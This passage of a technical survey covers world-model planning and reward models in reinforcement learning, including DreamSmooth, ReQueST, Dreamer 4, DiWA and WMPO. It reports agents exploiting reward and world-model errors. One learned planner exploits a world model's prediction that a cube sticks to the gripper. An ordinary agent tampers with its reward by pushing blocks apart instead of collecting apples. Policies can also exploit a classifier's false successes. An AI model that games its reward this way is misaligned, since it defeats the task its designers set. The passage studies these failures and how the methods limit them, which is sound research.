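In the two rooms, most of the gain comes from the critic. On the arm, the critic makes CEM worse, so RP1's advantage there must come from its search. A robot that did nothing would have scored 56% and 45% on the cube, so the cube scores overstate how well the robot did.

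RP1 was 13 times faster than CEM when one planner ran alone and 67 times faster when 50 shared a graphics processor. These speedups are smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts, from 9,000 to nine, because a graphics processor can run CEM's samples in parallel.

A learned search can also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. In some failed cube episodes, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper. Sommer and Schilling collected RP1's attempts, trained the world model further on them, and then retrained the planner. At 25 steps, success rose from 93% to 95% with this world model and from 85% to 93% with the other. They say this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

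Unlike HWM's planner, RP1 needs new training for every world model and goal distance. RP1's networks learn only from recordings, but choosing which trained version to keep took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, goal distance and world model. Running that many episodes on a real robot arm would be impractical. RP1 also plans over short blocks of motor commands, and Sommer and Schilling didn't test it on macro-actions or skills.

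## Reward models that read states, images or human ratings

A picture of the goal is enough to specify a task that ends once the scene matches the picture. For tasks a picture can't specify, such as "keep walking" or "stay away from the edge", the planner needs a reward for the states along the way.

In the real environment, a sensor, a game or a person can supply the reward. The states in an imagined rollout never happened, so the planner needs a function that computes a reward from what the world model predicts, whether that is a state, a latent state or an image.

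### Formulas and learned predictors

The simplest reward function is a formula over coordinates, as in DADS. It adds no errors of its own, but the world model has to predict every variable in the formula. A formula for "the drawer is shut" needs the drawer's position, which a robot with only a camera doesn't measure.

A network that reads latent states, such as Dreamer's reward predictor, also works with images, but the reward it predicts can be wrong even when the predicted state is right.

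Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, compared the two approaches on simulated robot-arm tasks. Their method improves a robot's skills by reinforcement learning inside a frozen world model. They tried three versions:

| World model trains on | Reward during imagined practice |
|---|---|
| Images | Network that reads the latent state and estimates the chance of success |
| Images and the true positions in the scene | The same kind of network |
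| Images and the true positions in the scene | Formula over positions decoded from the latent state |

Adding the true positions made learning faster and steadier, probably because the world model predicted more accurately. Replacing the network with the formula often improved the results further, even though the decoded positions can be slightly wrong. Chandra and colleagues still used the image-only version for their main results because a real robot doesn't have the true positions.

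### A lamp four pixels in size

A reward predictor can only use the information that the encoder kept. Suppose a camera image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if a small lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The lamp covers 2 × 2 pixels, so it accounts for 12 of the numbers, which are all 1 when it is on and all 0 when it is off. The lamp is on in half of the images, and the rest of the image doesn't reveal whether it is on.

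If the encoder leaves out the lamp, the decoder's best prediction for those 12 numbers is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 12 × 0.25 = 3 per image. Getting the overall brightness wrong by 0.05 gives an error of 12,288 × 0.0025, or about 31. An encoder with limited capacity therefore reduces the error about ten times as much by encoding the brightness as by encoding the lamp. If the lamp is on in only one image in 100, leaving it out adds an average of just 0.12 per image.

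The reward depends entirely on whether the lamp is on. If the latent state leaves out the lamp, it is the same in both cases, and the reward predictor can do no better than output 0.5 for each. A plan that switches on the lamp then scores the same as one that doesn't. Training the reward predictor for longer won't help, because its input doesn't include the state of the lamp.

One remedy is to train the encoder on rewards as well as images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a more general version, the value-aware loss, which trains a model to preserve values rather than every detail of the next observation. Both need a task, so they can't keep the encoder from dropping the lamp during pre-training without rewards. An encoder trained on one task's values may also drop a detail that the next task needs.

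Removing the decoder changes which details the latent state may lose. In the block-stacking planner of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, the encoder is trained only to make the next latent state predictable, so it keeps what affects the next state. Such an encoder is unlikely to encode the wallpaper, but it could also drop a lamp that affects nothing else.

A world model trained only on images doesn't always lose small details. In the DiWA experiments, the success rate for turning on an LED rose from 48% to 86% with such a model. However, the reward network may have relied on the arm's position as well as the light.

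### Rewards that the world model misses

Even when the latent state contains everything relevant, the reward predictor can miss a reward. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found that DreamerV3 often predicted no reward where the true reward was large. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to complete three jobs in order. The reward predictor didn't reliably detect that the second job was done, and the agent got stuck after the first. In another, the predictor missed the reward for dropping rocks into a truck, and the wheel loader often dropped them outside it.

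Timing is the suspected reason that the network fails to predict rewards. The image just before a block touches a bin looks almost the same as the image just after, so the exact step of the reward is hard to predict. If the reward is 1 and the network predicts it one step late, the total squared error is 2, because the network misses the real reward and also predicts a false one. Predicting zero throughout gives a total of only 1.

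DreamSmooth spreads each recorded reward over the neighbouring steps before training:

r̃ₜ = Σ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1.

The total reward stays the same. With the bell-shaped weights that worked best on most tasks, which have a standard deviation of three steps, a reward of 300 becomes a hump that peaks at about 40. The squared errors for a reward of 1 change as follows:

| Prediction | Original reward | Smoothed reward |
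|---|---|---|
| Right size, one step late | 2 | 0.005 |
| Zero throughout | 1 | 0.094 |

With smoothing, a prediction up to four steps late still has a lower loss than predicting no reward. The method is unrelated to Choreographer's "reward smoothing", the switch that protects skills from a noisy reward predictor.

Squared error can't be the full explanation, because DreamerV3 uses a different loss, which treats reward prediction as a choice among value ranges. Lee and colleagues tested this loss, squared error and absolute error on the robot arm, and smoothing helped with all three. Absolute error did much worse than the other two, which makes sense because the prediction that minimizes it is zero whenever a reward is less likely than not.

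Making the reward network bigger had almost no effect. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward helped, but the agent learned more slowly than with smoothing, and someone has to decide which rewards to oversample. Later agents still use oversampling. The DreamerV3-based agent in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (November 2026) draws a quarter of each training batch from stretches of experience that contain a success.

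Smoothing made the agent learn faster and perform better on the robot arm, the wheel loader and a task in which a robot hand turns a block. It made little difference on seven standard control tasks and six Atari games, where rewards are easier to predict. It also helped TD-MPC and MBPO on the robot hand task, although MBPO needed recordings from a trained DreamerV3 agent to get started.

The exception was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with a reward for each of 22 achievements. The agents earned 19 of these, and smoothing made the reward predictor better at detecting 15 of those 19, but the agent with bell-shaped smoothing still played worse than ordinary DreamerV3.

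Lee and colleagues suspected that bell-shaped weights cause false alarms, because they put part of the reward before the event, which requires predicting an achievement before it happens. To test this, they spread each reward in only one direction. The agent did best when the reward spread only to later steps, worse when it spread both ways, and worst when it spread only to earlier steps. They also proved that spreading rewards only to later steps leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the state includes the recent past.

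If the predictor misses a reward, the agent has no reason to visit the state where it occurs, but if the predictor wrongly assigns a reward to a state, the agent visits that state repeatedly, because both planning and policy training favor states with overestimated rewards.

### Asking people about imagined trajectories

Some rewards exist only in a person's judgement, such as whether a car is driving dangerously. People could rate the agent's real behaviour, but then the agent would have to drive dangerously before anyone could tell it not to. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had people's ratings in mind for trajectories that happen only in the world model. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

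1. Train a world model on recorded experience, such as random movements.
2. Use the model to construct trajectories that are worth asking about.
3. Ask the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several networks to predict these labels, and repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. Plan in the world model with the learned reward, using MPC.

The reward of a step is the average of three fixed values, one for each label, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities. If good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, a step that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the planner would choose to do nothing instead.

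In step 2, ReQueST uses gradients to search for four types of trajectory:

| Trajectory | What the labels can reveal |
|---|---|
| The networks disagree most | Cases that the networks can't yet judge |
| The predicted reward is highest | States that the networks wrongly rate as good |
| The predicted reward is lowest | More examples of danger |
| It differs most from earlier queries | Behaviour that nobody has rated |

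A planner searches for the trajectories with the highest predicted reward, so those trajectories matter most. If the networks predict too high a reward for some state, the user can correct them before the robot acts on the mistake.

The search maximises J(τ) + λ · log p(τ), where J measures one of the four properties and p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the world model. A low λ allows impossible trajectories that a user may not understand. A high λ keeps trajectories realistic but limits the queries ReQueST can generate.

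In the clearest test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. Methods that collected feedback only on real trajectories had no feedback about the trap, because the agent never went there in training. Their reward networks rated moving past the goal towards the trap as good, and the agent failed in 75% of the final tests. ReQueST's networks correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

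Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that only a method that can get feedback on unvisited places would succeed, so it is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. ReQueST also beat the other methods in a car-racing game with image inputs, where training and testing started from the same conditions. Realistic trajectories worked best there, while the map required unrealistic ones. In all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the user.

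### Apples, cliffs and hand-drawn rewards

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people and a first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

A contractor watched an imagined clip of 50 steps and drew a curve between −1 and 1 with the mouse, instead of choosing among three labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and became negative near danger. A network then learned to predict the curve's height from a single imagined image.

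With this reward alone, the agent would do best by standing next to an apple forever, since eating it makes it disappear. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That pattern usually means the agent has just eaten an apple.

Most of the human effort went into the world model:

| Data | Human time |
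|---|---|
| 15,000 recordings of people exploring the arena safely | 160 hours |
| 500 curves for random imagined clips | 8 hours |
| 200 curves for clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 2 hours |

To act, the agent used random shooting with 128 plans of 100 steps, and planned again after every 50 steps.

In the arena without walls, the agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving randomly ate one. An ordinary agent without a world model, which received the true rewards, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who made mistakes while exploring. Leaving these falls out of the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety afterwards.

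Another version tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. The environment signalled the reward through the distance between two blocks, and the ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. Its reward came from the curves people drew, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks.

The curves were essential. When Rahtz and colleagues went back to the three labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward network had almost no examples of success. A curve is informative for every clip in which an apple is visible. Performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, while more exploration data kept making the world model more accurate.

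The method depends on people recognising danger, and it works best when danger has warning signs. A robot approaches the edge of a cliff gradually, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper.

### Dreamer 4: rewards from a game's event log

Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Its rewards come from events listed in the recordings, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe, rather than from a formula or a person's ratings. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for completing it.

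After the world model is trained on video, it gets two more outputs. The policy output learns to copy what players did in a given task, and the reward output predicts the task's rewards at the current step and the next eight. The policy then improves by training on imagined rollouts that the reward output scores, while the main network stays frozen.

Successes are rare in ordinary play, so half of the training sequences for the two outputs show a player completing a task. The policy output learns to copy only these sequences. Hafner and colleagues drew the other half at random, and the world model keeps learning only from that half. If it trained mostly on successes, it would predict success too often, and even a perfect reward predictor would then give bad plans high scores.

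During imagined practice, the policy learns only from whether an action did better or worse than expected and ignores the size of the difference. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to balance tasks with different reward scales. It should also limit the harm from overrated states, since a large overestimate counts no more than a small one. A penalty keeps the policy close to the copied behaviour.

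The table shows how often different agents obtained each item in 1,000 one-hour games. None of them could practise in the real game:

| Item | Copying players, no pre-training | Copying players, pre-trained Gemma 3 | Copying players, pre-trained world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
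| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a vision-language model that was trained on far more data. The last two columns use the same world model, so the difference between them comes from practice in imagination. This practice had little effect on easy items but raised the rate for iron pickaxes by 12 percentage points, while pre-training the world model raised it by 16. The diamond result comes from seven games out of 1,000.

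During a game, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed task list of 25 entries, which starts with mining logs and ends with mining diamonds. If each task counts as a skill, people made all the choices between skills in advance. Hafner and colleagues leave it to future work to find such intermediate goals automatically.

The small-lamp problem also appears here. People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The item icons take up little of the image, yet they determine what the player can craft.

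### Success classifiers for real robots

A real robot has no event log, so it has to learn to recognize success. In DiWA, a world model with the Dreamer design learns from six hours of undirected play in a simulator. DiWA then uses 50 demonstrations per skill to train a policy and a success classifier, a network that takes a latent state and outputs the probability that the task is done. This probability is the reward while the policy practices for five million steps inside the world model.

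Average success over eight skills rose from 55% to 84% without any further practice in the environment. A similar method that practised in the simulator with the true success signal needed about 2.5 million steps to match this.

The main danger is that the policy learns to exploit errors in the frozen world model, since no new experience corrects them. Chandra and colleagues limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. They also tested the method on a real arm after four hours of recorded play, and its success at opening a drawer, closing it and pushing a slider improved substantially. But they warn that a policy that improves in the model may not improve on the robot, so people still have to test intermediate versions on the hardware.

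*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a world model that generates video instead of latent states alone, because the policy had learned from real images and its imagined practice was meant to look the same. The world model predicts eight frames at a time until it has generated a complete attempt at the task. A classifier then uses the video to give the whole attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

False successes can arise in the classifier or in the video. Zhu and colleagues took several precautions:

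- The classifier's negative examples include clips from failed attempts and clips from successful attempts shortly before the end. It therefore has to tell a finished task from a nearly finished one.
- The classifier judges complete attempts, because a reward for a short clip is harder to define and easier to exploit.
- The world model trains further on the policy's own attempts, including its failures. The large robot dataset used for pre-training contains mostly successes, and a model that has rarely seen a failure can't imagine one properly.

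The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of real successes it finds with the share of its reported successes that are real, was above 0.95 on every task. A failed attempt could still be counted as a success, because only one of its clips has to pass the threshold. If the classifier wrongly accepted one clip in 1,000 and these errors were independent, a failed attempt with 300 clips would pass 26% of the time. The real figure should be much lower because overlapping clips share most of their errors.

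Rare false successes also have a large effect on the policy. WMPO simulates a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. It discards groups in which every attempt has the same result. WMPO should therefore discard a group of eight failed attempts, but if the classifier mistakenly accepts one, that attempt scores about 2.6, compared with 1 for a real success in a group where half the attempts succeed.

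Despite this risk, the policy improved on four simulated tasks. The starting policy succeeded 33.6% of the time, and all three methods below could use the same number of real attempts:

| Method | 128 real attempts | 1,280 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the real attempts | 33.2% | 37.1% |
| Learning from pairs of successes and failures | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| WMPO | 47.1% | 57.6% |

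On a real robot that had to fit a square part over a stick with 5 mm to spare, success rose from 53% (16 of 30 trials) to 70% (21 of 30), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

DiWA and WMPO improve one policy instead of choosing among several. A planner could use the same classifiers to score each skill's predicted outcome, but its search might find the classifiers' mistakes faster because nothing keeps it close to a policy that already works.

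### Matching rewards without simulating anything

Sometimes an agent can pick a skill without a world model. Methods such as DIAYN give every skill its own reward function during pre-training. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) compare these functions with the new task's reward function, pick the skill whose function is most similar, and then fine-tune it.

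They measure similarity with a distance called EPIC:

1. Take a sample of states and transitions, and compute both rewards for each.
2. Remove differences between the two functions that can't affect which policy is best.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Leaving out step 2 for simplicity, suppose the task's reward is −3, −2 and −1 in three sampled states. A skill with rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the same states has a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0, although its rewards are on a much smaller scale. A skill with rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1.

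The comparison needs no trials in the environment or imagined rollouts, so it avoids compounding errors. In simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks, it used pre-trained skills more effectively than earlier selection methods. Adeniji and colleagues also extended it to sequences of skills.

The method requires a task reward that the agent can compute for any sampled state, rather than one it has to discover by trial and error. It also assumes that each skill is good at earning its own reward. The distance depends only on the two reward functions, not on where the robot is or what stands in its way. If a wall separates the robot from its target, the best match may still be the skill that heads straight for the target.

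Reward matching is enough when a single skill can do most of the task from wherever the robot starts, as with walking or standing up, and fine-tuning can complete it. When the right skill depends on obstacles or on what an earlier skill changed, the agent has to predict outcomes before scoring them.
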